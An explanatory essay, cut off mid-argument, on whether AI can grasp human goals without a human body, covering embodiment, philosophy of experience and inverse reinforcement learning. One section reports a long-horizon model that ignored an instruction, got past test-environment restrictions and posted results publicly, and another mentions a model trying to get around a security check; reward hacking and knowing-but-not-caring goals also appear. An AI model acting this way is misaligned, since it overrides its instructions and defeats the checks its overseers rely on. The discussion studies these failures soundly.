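# Can an AI system understand human goals without a human-like body or senses?

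## What does it mean for a machine to lack a human body and sensory world?

In cognitive science and artificial intelligence, embodiment means having a body that takes part in perceiving, acting and learning. People have such a body from birth, but most AI systems learn through much poorer inputs and outputs, such as text alone, or screen images and key presses. A human goal is a state of affairs a person wants or needs, whether or not they can put it into words, such as having a glass of water, getting an hour's sleep, or having nobody mention a stain on their shirt. Some researchers hold that a machine without a body can at most label such goals correctly, while others expect a large enough record of human life to contain whatever a machine needs to learn about them.

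Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) point out in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, their report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, that every intelligent system is a physical thing in a particular place. A computer in a data centre draws power and gives off heat, so it has a body, though not a human one. The dispute is over whether the features of a body help produce intelligence, and so whether a system that never had human bodily features can understand wants that grew out of them.

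### How a learning agent works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system repeatedly tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn more of a numerical reward. Researchers call the system the agent and everything outside it the environment.

1. The environment sends the agent an observation, which is a set of numbers such as the brightness of each dot on a screen.
2. The agent combines the observation with what it has kept from earlier turns. The result is its internal state.
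3. From this state the agent computes a probability for each available action, and takes one.
4. The environment changes, partly because of the action, and returns a new observation and a reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its behaviour, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely in similar states.

Training usually aims to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In this setting, "internal state" means stored information, not a bodily state such as hunger or fatigue.

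A reward contains no information about a person's reasons. Suppose a designer gives a household robot one point for each cup of tea it delivers. The robot gets the same point whether the person was thirsty, wanted to warm her hands or took the cup out of politeness.

In most settings, the agent never receives the full state of the world, only an observation that depends on it. Many different states can produce the same observation. This is called partial observability. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a robot in a corridor cannot sense what is behind a closed door. Memory makes up for some of the missing information. In the standard mathematical treatment, the agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, it raises the probability of the states that best explain what it observed and lowers the rest.

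People are partial observers too. They can't feel another person's thirst, so they infer it from a dry voice, a hot day or a remark. But each person knows their own thirst firsthand, and a machine without thirst has no such experience to draw on. Much of the argument about embodiment concerns how much that experience helps in understanding other people.

### A game player, a language model and a robot

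A typical game-playing agent receives a grid of pixel values many times a second and chooses among a handful of buttons. Its reward is the change in the score. If a character on the screen drinks from a flask whenever a blue bar runs low, the agent can learn that the game ends after the bar empties and that the flask refills the bar. Nothing in its inputs connects the flask with thirst. These narrow inputs need not limit the agent's skill. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems for which reinforcement learning on their own practice games worked better than learning from human play. Games suit this method because their rewards are clear and easy to verify.

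A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The billions of pages it trains on include many descriptions of people wanting things.

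Developers usually also train the model with reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback. People compare the model's responses, developers use these comparisons to train a second network to predict which response people would choose, and RL adjusts the language model towards responses that the second network scores highly. The people comparing responses have bodies, which affects their judgements. If a user had a fever, for example, people would not choose a response that advised going for a run. The model therefore gains some knowledge of bodies indirectly, through these choices.

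Developers also apply RL to computer tasks. The model receives a screenshot or the output of a program and writes text that software converts into clicks, keystrokes or commands. The reward depends on whether the model completes the task correctly, for instance whether its code passes the tests. The language model's situation is much like the game player's, except that it has already been trained on a large part of the human written record.

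A robot adds limbs and, usually, proprioception, the sense of where its body parts are and how they are moving. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and numerical proprioception data as inputs, and numerical robot actions as outputs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a larger model from the same family that controls a whole humanoid. Told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and sets it in place. A successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

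These robots do not have a body in the way a person does. Parada reports that the on-device model can control a new two-armed robot after a few hours of adaptation, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A person cannot change bodies this way. The transfer is imperfect, and Google DeepMind gives final success rates of 53.3% on one unfamiliar platform and 75.6% on another. The model card also lists no input for damage, temperature or remaining charge.

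### What the leading systems of 2026 take in

The best-known AI models now take images as well as text. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as output, with support for a tool that lets the model operate a computer. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The same roundup lists the same types of input and output for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By Anthropic's own figures, that model scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, so a model can be highly competent at computer tasks with only text and images as input and text as output.

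Some other developers' models accept more kinds of input. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), that model takes text, images, audio and video and returns text. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) quotes a post in which Meta says its small model Muse Ember accepts the same inputs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 also takes all four and returns text, according to its model card from Google DeepMind (2026). It plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model.

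None of these lists includes touch, smell, taste, balance or any signal from inside a body. Images and sound arrive as files or streams that someone else has usually chosen and framed.

A model that accepts images does not necessarily perceive them as people do. Kadambi and colleagues showed several models a point-light display, about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human figure, which people recognise at once. Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation. Later models identified the upright figure, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees caused errors in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those tests date from October 2025 and developers have since replaced all three models, so the results are better evidence of how uneven machine vision was then than of how well it works now.

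### Four things that "a human-like body" can mean

Arguments about embodiment often conflate four things: outward senses and limbs, internal needs, vulnerability to harm and death, and a childhood among people. People normally have all four, so they have little reason to separate them in everyday talk, but a machine could have any one without the others.

External embodiment means having outward senses and limbs with which to perceive and act on physical surroundings. Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" On their account, she draws on a sense of where she is sitting, how a hand grips a salt shaker and what movement would pass it along, and takes the question as a request. Robots have some of the senses and limbs that make up external embodiment.

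Internal embodiment means having internal states, such as hunger or fatigue in people, that the organism monitors and must keep within limits. Sensing these states is called interoception. Feedback loops hold body temperature, blood glucose and water balance within narrow ranges, and Kadambi and colleagues argue that this makes bodily signals a different kind of data from sights and sounds. A large change in body temperature harms a person, while a complete change in the view from a window need not.

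Paralysis can take away the outward part of having a body, such as movement, while leaving the inward part, such as thirst. At the Santa Fe workshop, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa described patients given drugs that block signals from nerves to muscles. They cannot move, but they stay conscious and think much as before. A commenter added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking. Millhouse and colleagues record that the commenter also noted that these patients had developed their abilities through earlier interaction with the world. The cases are evidence against the idea that thinking requires a moving body at every moment, but they do not settle what a mind needs while it is developing.

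Being vulnerable and mortal is different from having senses or needs. A living body can suffer damage that nobody can undo, and it will die. Someone under general anaesthetic senses nothing but is still vulnerable. An engineer could give a program something like a need by making it keep an energy level within bounds, but very little would be at stake if the engineer could restart it from a saved copy when it failed.

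People learn most of what they know about other people's wants by growing up among them. The psychologist Linda Smith told the workshop that children shape the data they learn from by moving about, picking things up, and following a parent's gaze. Millhouse and colleagues found that participants generally agreed this matters for children but disagreed about what it implies for machines. Some proposed training AI systems on recordings of what infants see and hear. Smith thought this might work but might not give the systems an infant's general capacity to learn. Others held that a learner must itself intervene in the world to test its ideas about cause and effect. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* argues that a generally intelligent system would probably have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do.

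Four ordinary experiences show how differently human goals lean on these parts.

Thirst starts from an internal shortage of water, and limbs are only a means of getting a drink. But what a thirsty person wants depends on more than the shortage. Someone fasting for Ramadan may be very thirsty at four in the afternoon and still not want the glass a helper holds out, because of a religious upbringing.

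Tiredness is also internal, but it isn't directed at one thing the way thirst is directed at water. It makes everything else take more effort. A tired person still wants to finish the report, see a friend and cook a proper dinner, but does only one of them. To an observer, this can look the same as boredom or reluctance, so tiredness is a good example of partial observability.

Pain involves the body's vulnerability as well as a feeling. A person in pain wants the feeling to stop and also wants to avoid the damage it signals, and these goals can conflict. A painkiller that lets a footballer finish a match on a torn ligament relieves the pain but risks further damage.

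Embarrassment may show in the body as a blush, but it comes from knowing what other people will think, not from a bodily need such as thirst or hunger. That knowledge depends on having lived among people and learned their rules. An embarrassed person often wants nothing to happen. A man who trips on the stairs, for example, would like everyone to carry on talking. A robot with excellent hands and a simulated appetite would be no closer to understanding this than a chatbot is. It might be further away, because chatbots learn from text such as novels, which often describe embarrassment, while data about a robot's joint angles contains nothing about it.

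### Why misreading a goal matters

Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, is hard partly because instructions and rewards capture intentions badly. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions on the front bumper. The robot learned to drive backwards, which fully satisfied the reward because it had no rear bumper to register collisions.

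Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more serious version in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). He imagines training a system on examples of happy people, labelled good, and of suffering people, labelled bad. The examples fit the goal that people should be happy, but they fit equally well the goal that there should be many human-shaped things proclaiming happiness. A powerful system with that second goal might build cheap animatronic dolls, because nobody would have thought to include a smiling doll labelled worthless. The body matters to alignment because what people leave out of their instructions and training data is largely what their own bodies and upbringing make too obvious to mention.

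Following instructions does not make up for lacking a human body and senses. A care robot might be told to bring water whenever a patient asks. The patient is thirsty but doesn't ask, because if she drinks she will need help to reach the toilet, which embarrasses her. The robot follows its instructions perfectly, and she becomes dehydrated.

A human-like body might help a machine understand people without making it care about them. Soares stresses that a system could work out exactly what people intend and still do something else. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

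### Two simple answers

One answer is that a body is necessary. Kadambi and colleagues write that present models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need" and, without models of a body, only label and classify. The group has since made its case in the journal *Neuron*, and its universities have presented it to the public. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) writes for the University of Southern California that the team expects embodiment to improve reasoning and safety. UCLA Health writes that the models lack both a body that interacts with the physical world and an awareness of that body's own states, such as fatigue. The paper is mainly a proposal, however, and Kadambi and colleagues note that existing tests of embodiment in these models measure outward abilities such as spatial reasoning. Claims about internal states such as hunger and fatigue have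 therefore had much less testing than claims about physical objects.

The other answer is that a system can do without a human-like body or senses if it has enough data. Percy Liang and Chris Potts, both then working on large general-purpose models, defended versions of this view at the Santa Fe workshop. Liang argued that large data sets allow many more inferences than people expect. Potts saw no reason why a model that learns from sequences of data could not come to understand language. He compared a system that receives only records of chess moves, without the rules or any notion of winning, to one that plays practice games for reward. He thought the first could learn a great deal, though it might need some minimal reward signal.

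Millhouse and colleagues also record objections to this position. Some training data, such as a person's own emotional responses, may be very hard to collect. And if "enough data" includes film, sound and the control of a robot, the position is much closer to the one it opposes.

The claim that understanding a human goal requires some part of human embodiment would be false if even one person or machine lacked that part and still judged new cases of the goal as well as anyone else. The claim that enough data can make up for lacking a body is harder to refute, because its defenders can always ask for more data. It would become much less convincing if AI systems kept misreading some human goals even as the supply of text, film and human feedback grew.

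## What is the difference between recognising a goal, understanding it and caring about it?

When people say a machine "understands" what somebody wants, they may mean only that it responds at the right moment, as a warning light does, or they may mean something close to a friend's sympathy. Nobody thinks a warning light needs a body, so it makes sense to ask separately for each meaning whether a body is needed.

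| | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Detecting that a known goal is present | Label new recordings of people correctly, according to whether they have that goal |
| Identifying | Inferring which goal, among several candidates, best explains someone's behaviour | Take behaviour that fits several goals and pick the one the person later confirms |
| Understanding | Knowing what would satisfy the goal, why it matters to the person and what they would trade for it, well enough to judge new cases | Say correctly what the person would want if circumstances changed in ways that no earlier example covered |
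| Knowing what it is like | Being familiar, from one's own case, with how it feels to have the goal | Pick out the feeling when it comes again, with no outward clue to what it is |
| Caring | Having a motive to act so that the person gets what they want | Act to meet the goal when this is costly and brings no reward |

A system can recognise a goal without understanding it, or understand it without caring about it. It can also care without recognising or understanding the goal. For example, a toddler who brings his crying mother a toy car cares about her without understanding what is wrong.

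Familiarity and caring are harder to test in a machine than in a person. A language model can describe labour contractions vividly because its training text contains descriptions of them, so its words are poor evidence that it knows the feeling. A system that acts helpfully while its developers reward helpfulness may only be pursuing the reward.

### A patient asks for pain relief

Suppose a woman is eight hours into her first labour. In her birth plan, she wrote that she wants to avoid an epidural (an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body) because she hopes to walk about. Now she says, "Please give me something for the pain."

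A monitor with a microphone picks up a patient's words and lights up a sign reading "pain relief", so it has recognised her goal. A few minutes later she says, "I can't do this any more." She might want a drug, to know how much longer this will last, or for her partner to stop talking. The monitor has only one label, so it can't distinguish between these goals.

A statistical predictor can recognise the goal of a patient in labour. It has learned from the records of thousands of births, and it uses her words, the hour and the timing of her contractions to estimate the probability of each of the three possible goals. Its top choice is usually right. Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal version of this task. Then the patient hears that her mother, who is stuck at an airport, will arrive in two hours, and the patient wants to be alert to greet her. The predictor's probabilities don't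 change, because none of its records mentions anything like this.

An experienced doctor who has never given birth asks her a few questions. He learns that she wants enough relief to rest between contractions, and that she would accept the epidural after all if the alternative were six more hours of this pain. He suggests gas and air, which she breathes through a mouthpiece and can stop whenever she likes. When he hears about her mother, he knows that this counts against any drug that would make her drowsy. He understands her goal without knowing how a contraction feels.

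His colleague, who has given birth, does know. She would recognise the feeling, and her memory of it may prompt her to offer help that he wouldn't think of. The memory may also mislead her. If her own labour was short and she managed without drugs, she might mistake the patient's request for panic.

A doctor who doesn't care could have all of this knowledge. She may have given birth twice and know exactly what the patient would choose. But her shift ends in ten minutes, so she says the anaesthetist is busy. Her understanding even helps her pick an excuse that the patient will believe.

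### What understanding adds to prediction

The doctor who understands can answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if things were different. Suppose a hospital has no anaesthetist at night, so midwives don't mention epidurals then and few women ask for one. A program that learns from the hospital's records will correctly predict few requests at night. But if a manager asks how many women would want an epidural if an anaesthetist were on duty, that prediction is the wrong answer, and the records contain no nights with an anaesthetist from which the program could learn a better one. The doctor can make a good estimate because he knows why women ask.

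He can also judge trade-offs. The patient might accept some drowsiness in exchange for pain relief in the afternoon, but not just before the birth, when she wants to be awake to hold the baby. He can also tell when she needs something other than what she asks for. If she asks for something stronger because air is leaking round the mouthpiece, she needs a better seal. If the hospital buys a device that nobody there has used before, he can work out whether it would suit her from how it affects pain, movement and alertness.

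All of these abilities produce predictions, though. A sceptic can say that the doctor just predicts better than the software, and that the difference would disappear if the software had enough records of anxious daughters and leaking mouthpieces.

The objection that an AI system is only a predictor is largely right, because understanding, as defined here, shows itself in judgements about cases, and those judgements are predictions of what a person would want. But a system can predict familiar cases well and still misjudge new ones. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways, and any hospital's records will contain only a tiny fraction of them. A system that stays accurate when the facts change must have learned something general about what patients want. If it has, the fact that it works by prediction is no reason to deny that it understands.

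Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models think, make a similar point about the word "just". A language model predicts text, but it doesn't follow that it just predicts text, any more than it follows that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. A more careful sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything it does" leaves out understanding a question, the sceptic has already assumed that the model doesn't understand.

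They also warn against treating mistakes as proof that a system has no mind, since children and adults often reason badly too. That is fair when the question is whether a mind exists, but it is weaker support for the claim that a system understands a particular goal. A system that keeps misjudging what women in labour would trade for relief doesn't understand that goal, even if it understands others.

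Other writers doubt that skill of any amount adds up to understanding. Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" and applies it to pocket calculators, chess programs and language models alike. A chess program plays superbly and has no clue that winning can bring fame or that losing can make a person bitter. The test for understanding gives the same verdict on the chess program, which can't say what a player would sacrifice to win a tournament. A language model can at least attempt an answer, so its case has to rest on how good the answers are. (The Chinese room, an argument that no program understands words merely by manipulating symbols, raises a separate issue.)

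### Mary, the bat and the vampire

Even a perfect predictor of human behaviour might lack empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes an example that Herbert Feigl published in 1958, in which a Martian with no feelings of compassion or piety watches people commemorate an armistice. Feigl assumes that the Martian can predict everything they will do and say, but it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings.

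Frank Jackson turned this kind of example into a formal argument in 1982. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has lived in a black-and-white room and has learned everything physical there is to know about how people see colour. One day she leaves and sees colours for herself. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
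2. There is some information about human colour vision that she does not have before her release.
3. Therefore, not all information is physical.

Most people share the intuition behind the second premise. In a survey that the encyclopedia cites, 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Many philosophers think that when she first sees red, she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, if John forgot that he was John, he could know that John is in Amsterdam without knowing where he himself is. Jackson intended the stronger conclusion that Mary learns a new, non-physical fact.

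Mary's case bears on goals because of how much she knows before she leaves. Her "physical information" covers every causal link between what people encounter, what happens in their brains and how they behave. A Mary who knew this much about labour pain could work out what any patient would ask for, refuse or give up in any circumstances. If she later had a baby, she might learn how labour feels, but the experience couldn't correct any of those answers. Real doctors and machines never have complete knowledge, however, and a remembered feeling might give them facts that would otherwise have to be collected from thousands of patients.

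Mary knows that the pain fills the patient's attention and keeps the patient from resting, and that the patient would give up walking to end it. One could object that Mary still doesn't fully understand the goal of relief, because understanding a goal includes knowing why it matters, and relief matters because of how the pain feels. But if knowing why relief matters requires having felt the pain, then a machine that can't feel pain fails to understand the goal by definition, as does a person born unable to feel pain, and evidence about their judgement is irrelevant.

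The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary learns no new fact. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) argues that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. In an earlier paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis also included the ability to predict one's own behaviour "by imaginative experiments". On this view, the doctor who has given birth can imagine herself in the patient's position and notice what she would want. Her colleague lacks this ability, so he must find the answer another way, such as by asking questions and drawing on past patients. A machine must do the same.

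Critics answer that a person can have the knowledge or the abilities without having both. Earl Conee imagines Martha, who can visualise any shade that lies between two she has seen. She hears that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, so she has the ability to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she uses that ability. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that people must know how an experience feels before they can acquire the abilities. These objections may rescue Jackson's argument against physicalism, but they don't support the claim that Mary was ignorant of anyone's goals, because she could already predict all of people's choices before she had the experience.

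Having had a feeling also isn't enough to know who else has it. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to one with red chairs and blue tables but no view of the sky. Marianna now knows what it is like to see red and blue, but she could still guess wrongly which of those colours other people see when they look at a clear daytime sky. Similarly, the doctor who has given birth can't be sure that this patient's pain resembles what she felt.

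Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, starts from a real animal. The two arguments often appear together, although, as Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, notes, Jackson took pains to distinguish his from Nagel's. Nagel's runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal has conscious experience if, and only if, there is something it is like to be that animal.
2. Bats have experience, and most of them perceive the world mainly by sonar, which is unlike any human sense.
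3. Human imagination draws its material from human experience. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.
4. So people can form no more than a sketchy idea of what it is like to be a bat.
5. Facts of this kind belong to a particular point of view, whereas physical science works by moving away from any particular point of view.
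6. So nobody yet understands how a physical account could capture what experience is like.

We can know most of what an animal wants without knowing what its experience is like. Nagel himself thinks that a bat's structure and behaviour give us good reason to believe it feels some version of hunger, fear and pain. A zoologist can know that a hungry bat wants a moth, and that it would abandon the moth to escape an owl, without knowing how sonar feels.

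The argument has more force when the goal is itself an experience. Suppose a man wants to smell his grandmother's kitchen once more. A Martian chemist with no sense of smell could reproduce every molecule in the air, but would have to ask the man whether it had worked. Nagel treats such gaps as a matter of degree, and suggests that a blind person who finds nearby objects by clicking might be able to imagine roughly what having a bat's sonar is like. A machine with no experiences would have nothing to extrapolate from.

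The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a claim that bears more directly on goals. Paul (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, argues that people facing a dramatically new experience can know very little about what their lives will be like for them afterwards. Her argument can be set against the standard theory of rational choice:

1. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected value. To calculate this, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.
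2. The value of some outcomes depends on what they will be like to live through.
3. If an experience is new enough, nobody can know what it will be like before having it.
4. So the person can't assign those outcomes a value, and can't do the calculation.

In an interview with The Good Men Project, Paul says that the theory works well for ordinary choices such as picking an ice cream flavour. Paul (2019), *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, contrasts these with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. His minions all recommend it, but they are already vampires, and the change may have altered what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses real cases in which people must decide whether to gain a sense through surgery. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the philosopher Fiona Woollard, after becoming pregnant, found it hard to explain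 her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant.

A woman who writes a birth plan before her first labour may not know how much she will value pain relief compared with being able to walk, even though she has a human body. Unlike Mary, she lacks knowledge of a goal. A doctor who has attended two thousand births may know better than she does how likely she is to change her mind, though he can't be sure that she will.

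A machine that never has an experience must rely on people who have had it, so it matters how much they can pass on. *Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath, 2024) examines a tension between two plausible ideas about knowing what an experience is like. One is that it requires having had the experience, and the other is that it requires knowing an answer to the question of what the experience is like. If an answer is enough, other people's testimony might supply at least part of it. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they learned something profound that they could have learned only through the experience. Such a feeling would not show that they had become better at judging what other parents want.

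### The genie knows but doesn't care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that brings about whichever future best fits the user's description. As a safeguard, it gives a terrible score to any future in which the user presses a "regret button". A burning beam then falls on the user before he can reach the button, and this future scores very well.

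A cleverer machine might know that he didn't want that and still do it. What people meant is a fact about the world, and a very capable system could know it in detail, but the system's goals determine what it tries to bring about, and those might give the fact no weight. It could correctly predict that its makers would be horrified, and carry on. The saying "the genie knows but doesn't care" makes this point in reply to the argument that an AI system intelligent enough to be dangerous is intelligent enough to work out what people meant.

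Telling the system to do what people really mean doesn't solve the problem by itself. Its developers have to build that aim in early, when the system may understand it badly. If training gives the system a slightly different aim, it has no reason to switch, even if it later understands the intended one perfectly. The saying therefore concerns a gap between understanding and caring, which can exist whether or not the system has a body.

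Language models learn a great deal about human concepts from vast amounts of human text before developers train them to act as assistants. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems will acquire strange motives with catastrophic results. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, says this early training probably gives models concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. He accepts that a model can know what honesty means without having any motive to be honest, but he thinks that having the concept early makes the model's motives more likely to form around it. By contrast, natural selection couldn't direct human motives straight at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness.

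As evidence, Carlsmith notes that fairly basic training has produced human-like, well-behaved models whose good behaviour carries over reasonably well to new situations. Researchers who look inside the models also often find representations that people can interpret, though he warns that they may be noticing the ones that are easiest to read. This is better evidence that models have human-like concepts than that they have human-like motives, since a system that knows what people want but pursues something else could behave well for a long time. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the motives of current systems, if they have any, are quite alien. He hopes such systems can still be safe if they reliably refuse to act against human control, much as an image classifier can be useful without seeing pictures as people do.

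### A model that posted to the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that acted against a plain instruction. In an internal test, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Restrictions on the test environment should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a way past them and made its submission. OpenAI soon closed the submission, though other contestants had already seen and used the idea. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

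The instruction was clear and had nothing to do with bodily needs, but OpenAI published none of the model's reasoning about the submission, so we can't tell whether this was a failure of motivation. The model may have misunderstood, wrongly concluding that the contest's rules took priority. It may have lost track of the instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Or the model may have known that it was supposed to use Slack and given more weight to completing the contest's steps. The hour it spent getting past the restrictions fits this last explanation, but a model that had forgotten the instruction might have treated the restrictions as a technical fault.

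Another incident in the same account gives stronger evidence of failed motivation, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security check. OpenAI could learn more about the contest failure by giving a fresh copy of the model both sets of instructions and asking where the results should go. If it answered "Slack", the original failure would more likely be one of memory or motivation than of understanding.

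## What can a learner with narrow sensors and actions find out about human goals?

Reward can teach a system to tell two human goals apart only if the difference between them affects what the system receives. If it doesn't, longer training won't help. This is easiest to see in a machine with very few inputs.

### A thousand presses of a button

Suppose a program controls the heating in Anna's flat. It reads the thermostat and registers when she presses a button marked "warmer". Each press costs it a point, so it learns to run the heating in a way that keeps her from pressing. She might want the air to be at 21°C, or she might want to feel warm. The program starts with a probability of 0.7 for the air and 0.3 for feeling warm. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new observation on the odds that she wants to feel warm:

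new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if she wants to feel warm ÷ probability of the observation if she wants 21°C air)

On ordinary days, Anna feels cold exactly when the air is below 21°C. Each press is then equally probable under either goal, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. After a thousand presses, the program may be excellent at preventing them, but its probability that she wants to feel warm is still 0.3.

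Then Anna gets a fever. The thermostat reads 21°C, but she is shivering, and she presses the button. If she just wanted 21°C air, she would press it only by mistake, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. If she wants to feel warm, the probability is more like 0.8. The odds that she wants to feel warm were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 8 (0.8/0.1) gives 24 to 7, or a probability of about 0.77. A second press on another feverish day would raise it to 0.96.

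This calculation assumes that the program has information about Anna's fever. Suppose it doesn't, and she has a fever one day in a hundred. On the other days, she presses by mistake at 21°C with probability 0.1, whichever goal she has. The probability of a press at 21°C is then 0.107 if she wants to feel warm and 0.1 if she wants 21°C air. A press therefore raises the program's probability that she wants to feel warm only from 0.30 to 0.31.

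To learn from Anna's press, the program has to know that she is ill today and that fever makes people feel cold. A skin sensor could detect her temperature, or she could type "I've got flu". A medical textbook would explain the shivering. A body that ran fevers could also teach the program about shivering, but it wouldn't reveal that Anna was ill.

Narrow actions limit the program too. If it could heat Anna's chair as well as the air, it could let the air fall to 19°C while keeping the chair warm, and check whether she pressed. Because it controls only a boiler, it has to wait for an unusual day when the air is cool but the chair is warm.

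### Inferring a goal from a choice

The heating program compares two goals that a designer wrote down in advance, but inverse reinforcement learning usually searches a much larger set. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as recovering a reward function from demonstrations by an expert. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the method looks for the function that best explains what the expert did. A machine that has the reward function can work out a new course of action in a new situation, where copying the expert may fail.

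People don't always choose the best option, so researchers often assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(value − cost), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. An option whose value minus cost is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

Suppose an observer sees Ravi walk past café A to café B, which is farther away. The walk to A takes 1 unit of effort and the walk to B takes 3. His favourite café is worth 2 units more to him than the other. Before seeing him walk, the observer thinks each café is equally likely to be his favourite.

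If B is the favourite, its extra value exactly makes up for the longer walk, so Ravi goes there with a probability of 0.5. If A is the favourite, A is better by 4 in total, so he goes to B with a probability of 0.018. The probability that B is his favourite is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.018), or about 0.97.

But the way to A includes a flight of stairs, and Ravi has a bad knee, so the effort of getting to A is really 6 for him. He would probably go to B even if he preferred A, so the same walk is much weaker evidence of which he prefers.

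| What the observer believes about the way to A | Probability of walking to B if B is the favourite | Probability of walking to B if A is the favourite | Resulting probability that B is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs Ravi 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| It costs Ravi 6 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The observer needs a correct body model, a representation of what Ravi's body can do and how difficult or painful each action is for him. More observations don't make up for a wrong model. Suppose Ravi prefers A, and over ten days he goes to B seven times and to A three times, which is about what the formula predicts for him. An observer who doesn't know about his knee will conclude, at odds of more than a billion to one, that he prefers B, while an observer who knows about it will conclude, at odds of more than seven thousand to one, that he prefers A, because he would be unlikely to climb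 painful stairs three times for coffee he liked less.

An observer without knees could learn that stairs hurt Ravi, because he might mention the pain or limp. But the observer also needs to know how much they hurt him. An observer who put the difficulty of reaching A at 2 instead of 6 would still be 94% sure, after the first walk, that B was the favourite. Someone who has had a bad knee may estimate the difficulty better, although their knee may have hurt more or less than Ravi's. A machine could estimate it from the choices of many people with bad knees.

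Ravi's choices on this one street depend only on how much he values the coffee minus the effort of getting it, so an observer can't tell from them whether he is avoiding the stairs or the coffee. If A installed a lift and he started going there, the observer would know he had been avoiding the stairs.

### When goals and mistakes look the same

Observing Ravi in more places can distinguish the effects of his taste from those of his knee, but it may not distinguish his goals from his mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a machine that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. It would learn nothing from further observation, but it would still have to work out what the person wants.

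A person can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner would ignore it and produce that behaviour anyway. If Ravi goes to café A, he might love it, or he might hate coffee and be very bad at getting what he wants.

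The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The remedy fails for the following reasons:

1. A short program can turn any fitting pair into the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
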